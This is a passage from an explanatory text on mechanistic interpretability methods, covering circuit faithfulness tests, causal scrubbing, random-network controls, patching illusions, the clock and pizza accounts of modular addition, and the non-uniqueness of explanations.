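But an earlier experiment had shown that this was not enough. When Wang and colleagues deleted all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backups. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers all along, but one normally seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups exist because the model was trained with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, but they did not test this.

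Deletion experiments can be misleading because the backups take over when the name movers are deleted. A researcher who saw a 5% drop after deleting the name movers might conclude that they hardly matter, although they do most of the copying when the model runs normally.

*Completeness* is meant to detect missing parts of this kind. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself. If we delete the first circuit from the model, the model still works, but if we delete it from an explanation that mentions only that circuit, nothing is left. So Wang and colleagues required the circuit and the model to behave alike whichever set of the circuit's parts they removed from both:

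incompleteness for a set K = |gap of the circuit without K − gap of the model without K|

There are about 67 million sets of 26 parts, so they could only check a sample. The circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads. Then they searched for bad cases, by adding one part at a time to make the score worse, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09. This is 87% of the model's original gap. (That it matches the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

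*Minimality* requires every part to make a difference, at least once some other parts have been removed. All 26 heads passed, though some made a difference of only about 1% of the original gap.

Different circuits scored best on different measures. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers scored better on faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the model's gap, closer than the full circuit. But random deletions showed much more easily that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

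Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Williams and colleagues recommend more behavioural experiments like this, which look for the errors that a particular mechanism should produce. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that somebody could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation did not cover.

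### Testing what an explanation says doesn't matter

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*. An explanation of what a part of the network does implies which differences between inputs that part ignores. For example, if a part only detects whether a name occurs twice, then its activation on a sentence with a repeated name should be replaceable with its activation on any other such sentence without hurting performance. Causal scrubbing randomly makes all the replacements the explanation allows, throughout the network, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

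The counting network for XOR, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, shows how this can expose a mistake. Here are two explanations of h₁ and, for each, one replacement it allows when the input is (1, 0).

| Explanation of h₁ | Permitted replacement | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts the ones | Its value on (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| It reports whether x₁ is on | Its value on (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

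The second explanation treats (1, 0) and (1, 1) as the same because x₁ is on in both. But h₁ is 1 in one case and 2 in the other, so the replacement changes the answer.

This test is harder to pass than a deletion test because the explanation has to specify which differences between inputs don't matter for each part. But an explanation that treats every difference as relevant can't fail. If somebody just says that h₁ depends on both inputs, the test allows replacements only from identical inputs, which never change anything. The test also can't distinguish between explanations that group the inputs in the same way, such as "h₂ is active when both inputs are on" and "h₂ measures how far the sum exceeds one".

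Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation. It follows every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Much recent work uses a related test in which researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and make the same replacement in both. The score is the proportion of replacements for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. If it does so for all such replacements, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

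### Deleting transistors

Researchers can study how much deletions reveal by trying them on a machine that engineers already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, and treated the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. They deleted each of the simulation's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games still started.

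Deleting any one of roughly 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and deleting any one of about as many others made no difference. The interesting transistors were those whose deletion stopped only some of the games. Someone might call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if deleting it stopped only Donkey Kong.

Donkey Kong does need that transistor, but no engineer designed a part of the chip for Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out general operations, such as adding two digits, and the three games happen to depend on them differently. A complete list of which deletions stop which games would not show that the chip fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one at a time, which is the first thing an engineer would explain.

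This result is a strong objection to cataloguing the effects of deletions, but a weaker one to experiments that test an idea about how the system works. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors adds numbers could set its inputs and check whether it outputs their sum. Wang and colleagues did something closer to this when they tested whether the early heads pass on a name or a position. But a researcher has to suspect that the transistors add numbers before testing it, and deleting transistors does little to suggest that idea.

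### Meanings that depend on the examples

Researchers often decide what to test by looking at the text that activates a neuron most, but this can mislead them. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron could appear to have a clear meaning in one collection and an equally clear but different meaning in another (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an early case in which neurons only appeared to encode a concept.

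The same thing can happen in the XOR network. If one researcher's examples all have x₂ = 0, h₁ is active exactly when x₁ is on. If another researcher's examples all have x₁ = 0, h₁ is active exactly when x₂ is on. The two could give h₁ different labels that each fit their own data perfectly, and neither would discover that h₁ counts how many inputs are on.

Interventions don't remove this problem by themselves, because researchers also have to choose which inputs to intervene on. In the first set of examples, replacing h₁ with its value from another input where x₁ is on never changes the output. The explanation "It reports whether x₁ is on" therefore passes causal scrubbing on that set, but it fails when the researcher includes (1, 1).

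### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The scan measured activity in so many places that some matched the emotions by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability needs a similar check. They ask what a method finds when applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method also produces a convincing explanation of that network, its explanation of a trained network is less impressive.

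They tried this with *probes*, simple models that learn to read some property from a network's activations. In their main comparisons, they trained the same probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies.

| What the probe had to read | Network | Result against guessing | Result against random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer did better | No layer was reliably better |
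| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Layers did better | Only the middle layers were reliably better |
| Where a named place is on the map | Pythia-160m | Much better, even before the first layer | Reliably better by the final layers, by a small margin |

Probes do so well on random networks because the words are already in the input. Random weights scramble the information about the words without removing all of it, and a probe can often recover enough of it to succeed. In the experiment on places, the researchers left the model's initial word vectors intact and randomised only the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the initial vectors and about 38% after all the random layers.

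BERT's early and late layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but a probe's success there is no evidence that they computed any of it. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing mixes what the network computes with what its input already contains, and comparing it with accuracy on the random copies helps to separate the two.

The test itself is simple. If k of the 100 random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

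(k + 1) ÷ 101

So even if no random copy does as well, the p-value is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes only observe a network, but more elaborate methods have similar problems. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random language models. They also cite a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks. This can happen because the methods may allow very flexible ways of matching an algorithm's variables to activations, and a flexible enough matching can itself perform the algorithm's computation.

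Random controls are easy to run, and there seems to be no good reason to leave them out. But Méloux and colleagues themselves call them a low bar, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways. If a method gives better results on the trained network than on random copies, training put something there for it to find, but the researcher's description of it could still be wrong.

### A patch that works by another route

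Many interventions change one direction in a network's activity, a combination of neurons, and leave the rest alone. If the model then behaves as though some property of the input had changed, that doesn't necessarily mean it normally uses the direction to represent that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the change may instead activate a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model doesn't normally use.

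A small made-up network shows how. It takes an input x, which is 0 or 1, and has three internal values:

a = x
b = 0
c = x
output = 2b + c

The output is always x. The network computes it through c alone, since a has no effect on the output and b is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction in which a and b rise together. This means replacing the sum a + b with its value from another input and keeping the difference a − b unchanged. When x is 0, both a and b are 0. When x is 1, their sum is 1. So patching the sum from x = 1 into x = 0 sets a and b to 0.5 each. Since c is still 0, the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as if x had been 1. The reverse patch also works. When x is 1 and the sum comes from x = 0, a becomes 0.5, b becomes −0.5, and the output is −1 + 1 = 0.

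The direction plays no part in how the network works, even though this result is perfect by the usual standard. The direction combines a, which carries the information but has no effect, with b, which has an effect but never carries the information. The patch moves information from a to b, which never happens when the network runs normally.

Patching a and b separately shows why the result is misleading. Changing a does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and copying b from another input does nothing because b is always 0. Patching c changes the output as expected.

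Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers who patch a direction need further evidence that the model uses it, not that they should stop patching directions. They reported the effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences Wang and colleagues had used, among other cases.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagreed with how Makelov and colleagues defined an illusion. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied permutation networks.) Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, so a search for illusions can reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. They also said that Makelov and colleagues' examples had moved the field forward.

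The follow-up test of patching each part separately can mislead. Suppose that a and b both copy x and that the output is max(0, a + b − 1), so the network needs both. Patching either one from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 leaves the output at 0, while patching both raises it to 1. The network does work through the combined direction, but a researcher who tested only the separate parts would reject it. To tell this case from the dormant one, the researcher has to check how the parts behave without intervention, and in particular whether b ever varies with x.

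### Scores that depend on the method

Even when the circuit and the set of sentences stay the same, the measured faithfulness depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the name circuit, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Choice by Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect on the score |
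|---|---|---|
| Remove whole heads | Remove individual connections between parts | Much higher |
| Replace with an average | Replace with the value from one other sentence | Lower |
| Keep circuit heads only at the positions the circuit names | Keep them at every position or ignore positions | Lower when the test ignores positions |
| Average over about seven sentences per template | Average over more sentences | Higher |
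| Average the gaps, then take a percentage | Take each sentence's percentage, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so the test closest to their claim keeps only those connections at those positions and removes all others. On that test, the typical score was well over 100%.

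The order of averaging, in the last row of the table, can change the result. Suppose the full model has a gap of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit has a gap of 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Taking percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The circuit's gap differs from the full model's on both sentences, and both averages partly hide this.

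The real circuit's scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A percentage can become this large when the full model's own gap is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

They argue more broadly that the method of removal partly determines what the circuit is supposed to explain. Replacing a head's output with zero also deletes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that still works must include whatever supplies that information. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Both are reasonable things to explain, but one score can't describe both. The 87% is therefore less worrying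 than it might look, as long as the reader knows which of the two it applies to. For the same reason, a circuit that scores 90% in one study is not necessarily better than one that scores 80% in another.

### Networks with known answers

Researchers can judge a method by applying it to a network whose mechanism they already know. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a program called Tracr builds directly from written instructions, without training. One of these transformers takes a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that were the letter x.

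Even here, the correct circuit depended on the test. One connection in this network carries only information about each character's position. Replacing its activity with activity from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string, but replacing it with zero removes the information and breaks the network. Earlier researchers had included this connection in their answer key, then tested three automatic methods that use activity from other inputs as the replacement, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to that kind of replacement, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

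Networks written by hand may also be easier to explain than trained ones. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to avoid this problem. It consists of small transformers trained so that their weights look natural but their parts carry out a known algorithm. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, extends the comparison to ordinary language models. Half of it tests how well methods find circuits, and the other half tests whether the features a method finds behave, when patched, like the variables in an algorithm that the researchers specify. In the second half, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, and the best method learned from examples of the variable it was looking for.

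Published circuits are a poor standard for grading a language model's interpretability research, because the model could score well by recalling a circuit without investigating anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name circuit. GPT-5 presents its list of heads as the one "reported" in earlier work, which it credits to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

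The answer also shows how someone can know the parts without knowing how they connect. Its overview correctly names the main kinds of head, but describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the score of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads change where the name movers attend, and that the name movers then affect the score.

### Saying which causal question was asked

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that each study state the exact quantity it is trying to measure, which statisticians call the *estimand*. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy and illustrate it with a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests.

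| Question | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do these activations differ when the model refuses? | Someone can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer produces the refusal |
| Does changing them change how often it refuses? | Changing them affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
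| On this prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on any other |

Evidence for a claim in one row doesn't establish the claim in the next. For example, adding a direction to a model's activity may reliably make it refuse. Joshi and colleagues call this a control handle. This doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it refuses normally. The direction might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

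Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how common the problem is. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to say more than the evidence supports, often because of a single word. An author who writes that a head "encodes" something, or that a set of heads is "the" circuit, seems to claim more than that changing those heads affected the output. Joshi and colleagues present this as a pilot study and do not say that half the findings are wrong. They had to assign a meaning to verbs that different authors use differently, so a more charitable reader would count fewer such claims.

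They also hold that patching usually shows that changing some parts is *sufficient* to change the behaviour, but not that those parts are *necessary* for it. They treat necessity as a claim of the third kind, a counterfactual. This may seem odd, because a researcher can run the network on the same prompt again without those parts and see what happens. Counterfactual claims about people are hard to check because a person's situation can't be repeated exactly.

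Whether the name movers were necessary for the answer "Mary" depends on what the researcher holds fixed. If the other heads can respond to the deletion, the name movers were largely unnecessary, since the gap shrinks by only 5%. If the researcher holds the backup heads at their original activity, the deletion should have a larger effect. Both experiments are easy to run and answer clear questions, but "necessary" could refer to either one, which is a good reason to state the quantity measured.

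### What a passed test leaves open

Interventions are most useful for refuting explanations. If changing x₂ changes h₁, then the explanation that h₁ represents only x₁ is wrong. But sometimes a prediction fails because of a wrong assumption behind the experiment, not a wrong explanation. The prediction that deleting the name movers would ruin the answer assumed both that they copied the name and that no other head would take their place. It failed because the second assumption was wrong.

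A successful prediction supports an explanation more strongly the less likely that success would have been if the explanation were false. Almost any explanation that mentions an important head predicts that deleting the head will do damage, so the damage is weak evidence for any one of them. The experiment on names and positions gives much more support, because an explanation based on names alone predicted the opposite result. Several explanations can still pass the same test, and more than one may pass every test anyone has thought of.

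How the parts work together is the hardest thing to show by experiment. Most experiments change one part or group of parts and record one number at the output. The name circuit's 26 parts form 325 pairs, but its worst failures appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed larger sets that mixed several kinds of head. They usually couldn't interpret those sets and left them for later work.

When Wang and colleagues measured the circuit, they also left in place all the layers of ordinary neurons that sit between GPT-2 small's attention layers. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. So the 87% is the result for 26 heads working with thousands of neurons whose contribution the explanation doesn't describe.

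*Unboxing the Black Box* similarly complains that most studies in the field locate a feature, find a circuit or separate overlapping features, and that these pieces "fall short of providing a holistic understanding" of a network. Researchers can test a claim about how the pieces fit together. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did this for permutation networks when they worked out which values have to match from neuron to neuron. But they had to propose the pattern before they could test it, and successful deletions alone would not have shown them what it was.

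## Is there one correct explanation of a network?

When two explanations of a network pass the same tests, one may be wrong in a way nobody has tested yet, or both may be right and describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which is true of networks that add numbers as on a clock face.

### Two ways to add on a clock

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. This is addition *modulo* 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. Most of the networks in this dispute add modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

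Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned a task of this kind. They found that it represented the numbers as points on circles and added their angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 o'clock is at 300° and three hours is 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° past the top, where the 1 is. A network stores a point's coordinates instead of its angle, so to add angles A and B it needs formulas such as

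cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

These formulas multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that the transformer's attention did the multiplying. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the *clock* algorithm. They then trained a similar network with fixed attention, which could not multiply this way. It still learned the task, and they proposed that it used a different method, the *pizza* algorithm.

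The pizza algorithm averages the two points to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint of 9 and 11, which also add up to 8, lies in the opposite direction, toward 10. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 8 lies on the line from 4 to 10. Each sum has its own line, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. The network only has to identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

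However, the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two points move apart. Its distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|, and this factor appears in the score for each candidate answer, whose angle is C:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

Each of these four pairs adds up to 8. The lead is the right answer's score minus the score of an answer one hour off.

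| Inputs | Angle between them | Distance of midpoint from centre | Lead, clock | Lead, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 5 | 60° | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 7 | 180° | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm can't add 1 and 7 because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, and those have a different sum.

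A network can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In Zhong and colleagues' network, consecutive numbers are 3/59 of a turn apart on one circle and 17/59 of a turn apart on another. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite each other on the first circle, so their midpoint is only 0.03 of the radius from the centre, compared with 0.93 on the second.

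Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by restricting the network to some of its circles. With one circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. By contrast, a network with ordinary attention answered every question correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on how much the inputs differed. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

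### One algorithm underneath?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. The proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows one calculation to be replaced with several smaller ones.

Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. The second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number for every pair of remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 = 91.

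This gives a way to add modulo 91. Divided by 7, 45 and 56 leave remainders of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The answer must be 10, because it is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Ordinary addition agrees, since 45 + 56 = 101, which is 10 more than 91.

The theorem can't divide up addition modulo 59 in this way, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version, in which a neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles, rather than numbers with exactly the same remainder. On the circle where consecutive numbers are 3 fifty-ninths of a turn apart, the neighbours of 0 are 20 and 39. A neuron that responds to 0 will also respond to them, so this circle alone can't reliably distinguish the right answer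 from one that is 20 too high, but other circles can. If a simplified network uses the circles with spacings of 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 1 on each, for a total of 3. The answer that is 20 too high scores 0.99, 0.08 and 0.86, for a total of 1.94.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, much as the number of factors does in the exact theorem. The trained networks followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, which can be factored, the networks also tended to use circles that group numbers by exact remainder.

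There is strong evidence that first-layer neurons follow simple waves around these circles. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with idealised waves and keep accuracy at 100%. The step from waves to the Chinese Remainder Theorem adds less, because they define an approximate group so broadly that any neuron following such a wave is active on one. They also hope to extend their account to permutation networks, citing the coset account, which had already failed as a complete explanation of those networks.

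Much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for what a network does with one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a general recipe for searching a network of roads. Two programmers could follow that recipe but store the list of places to visit differently. At that level, both teams could be right. But only the pizza account explains why a network restricted to one circle fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on it.

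Researchers also disagree about the facts. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons that use the same circle and examined each group as a whole. In both the clock model and the pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks could use the clock algorithm but don't learn it in practice.

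If they are right, the clock account was wrong about what these networks do with one circle, and describing the networks at a different level would not make it correct. However, a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why the two models' scores depended so differently on the distance between the inputs. The studies do agree that the circles exist, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity of networks trained on this task.

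### Tens of thousands of explanations

An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They counted every explanation that met the criteria in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example was a network for XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

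They searched in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then tried to label each neuron in those parts as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, each with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels. Second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose values matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. The network therefore had 45,702 explanations that met the criteria, and most were incompatible with one another.

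The comparing network for XOR shows how rival explanations can arise. One of its hidden neurons is active when only x₁ is on, the other is active when only x₂ is on, and the output is their sum. We could say that the network returns 1 if *either* neuron is active, or that it returns 1 if *exactly one* is. These are different logic gates, but both descriptions fit the network on ordinary inputs because the two neurons are never active together. If we force both to be active, the output is 2, and we would have to decide whether to count that as a 1.

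Larger networks had many more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

These counts depend on how strict the criteria are. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers when run alone, even if the rest of the network contained a working duplicate. Some of these circuits would fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the name circuit. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, including a requirement to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. But they doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough. It would be odd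 to dismiss an explanation because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one.

Researchers can't count every explanation of a language model, but they can look for alternatives.

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the input while keeping the task the same produced circuits with different parts, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were interchangeable, in that they carried out the same function.
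- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher has to make during an analysis. The resulting circuits were *not* interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Interchangeable circuits may be copies or versions of one mechanism, so they are much less of a problem than circuits that do different things. When the circuits do different things, the researchers' conclusion depends on choices they could reasonably have made differently.

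### When the translation does the work

Intervention tests are supposed to narrow down the candidate explanations, and causal abstraction is the most general theory of how they do so. Atticus Geiger and colleagues develop the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact. A good summary of such a system has to leave out most of these variables without misrepresenting how the system works.

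Before researchers can make the same replacement in an algorithm and a network, they have to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. They use an *alignment map*, which reversibly translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable. They then replace a variable's coordinates with their values from another input, translate all the coordinates back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

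If the map leaves the activations unchanged, the test patches individual neurons. With a linear map, researchers can patch directions instead. The definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated maps, which can make the test meaningless.

For example, suppose the first layer of a network just copies the inputs x₁ and x₂, and later layers compute XOR. Someone claims that the first layer already computes v, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. To test this, we translate the layer's activations (x₁, x₂) into (v, x₂), which is reversible because v and x₂ together determine x₁. We then run the network on (0, 0), but replace v with its value for the input (1, 0). This makes (v, x₂) equal to (1, 0), which translates back to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the network returns 1, as predicted. The prediction is correct for all 16 pairs of inputs. The claim scores 100% even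 though the first layer only copies its inputs, because the translation itself computes XOR and the reverse translation undoes it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. With no limit on the alignment map, *any* algorithm that solves a task matches *any* network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can;
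- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- every output can result from some pattern of activations at each layer;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.

The counting network for XOR breaks the second condition because its hidden neurons take the values 1 and 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no translation can recover which input was on from those values. However, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this condition, if we ignore rounding.

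Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their proof, since some of the networks they tested couldn't do the task. They used sentences like those about Mary and John, and an algorithm that records which of the two names comes up again. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights. They also followed a 410-million-parameter model through training. It only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the flexible map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. The score with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

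This seems to be a good reason to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that this makes sense if researchers have reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly. But there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing some of the task too.

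Testing the map on new examples also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map did badly, which suggests it had partly memorised the names. But this test only detects maps that don't generalise. The map in the XOR example would pass because it works for every possible input, yet it is still misleading about where the computation happens.

The theorem is compatible with a network having a particular algorithm, but it shows that a perfect score is weak evidence for one unless the translation is too simple to have performed the computation itself. Deciding how simple the translation must be is hard, and researchers did not settle a similar argument about probes.

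### Splitting a feature

Some interpretability researchers talk about carving networks at their joints, Plato's metaphor for dividing something into its natural parts. Williams and colleagues use the name "One True Decomposition" for the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

The assumption that a network has one correct explanation affects how researchers interpret *feature splitting*. When they set a sparse autoencoder to learn more patterns, one pattern may split into several more specific ones. For example, a pattern for dogs might become one for spaniels and one for terriers. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to decide which set of patterns is right, and tend to treat this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet.

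A small calculation shows why the autoencoder can't decide for them. Suppose a network represents a spaniel by adding two perpendicular directions, one of length 3 for "dog" and one of length 1 for "spaniel". An autoencoder whose patterns all have length 1 could describe this exactly in two ways:

| Patterns in the list | Amounts needed for a spaniel | Total penalised |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "spaniel" separately | 3 and 1 | 4 |
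| One combined "spaniel dog" pattern | √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 | 3.16 |

The training penalty favours the combined pattern because its total is smaller, and would do so even if every later part of the network used only the "dog" direction. A longer list therefore isn't necessarily closer to how the network itself divides things up.

Someone who believes in one true decomposition could reply that experiments can settle the matter. If changing "spaniel" to "terrier" never affects what the network does, then "dog" is the real feature. This is a good test, but its result may depend on which behaviour is tested. For example, the breed might strongly affect how the model describes the dog's ears without affecting whether it writes "it barked".

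Williams and colleagues think we should expect this. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one correct level at which to explain life. According to *explanatory pluralism*, science often needs several models that divide up the same thing differently for different purposes. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so the dog list and the breed list can both be good.

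Pluralism accounts well for feature splitting, but not for the 45,702 explanations of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. If a neuron computes AND as a step towards the answer in one explanation and OR in another, we can't reconcile the two by saying that they serve different purposes.

### Rivals that translate into each other

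A position between these two is that several explanations are acceptable if there is a way to translate between them. For example, classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe a moving object with different quantities but predict the same motion. Méloux and colleagues mention them as theories that coexist even though their accounts of what exists seem to conflict. Few physicists worry about which is correct, because they know how to translate between them.

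Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make this idea precise for networks by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether the activity of one network's variants is as similar to the other network's activity as it is to that of the network they were made from, allowing only for a linear transformation.

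They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list, and the other two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the counting algorithms. On the task with Mary and John, two versions of GPT-2 resembled each other, and so did Pythia models of different sizes, but similarity between the two families averaged only 0.13. This agreed with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models.

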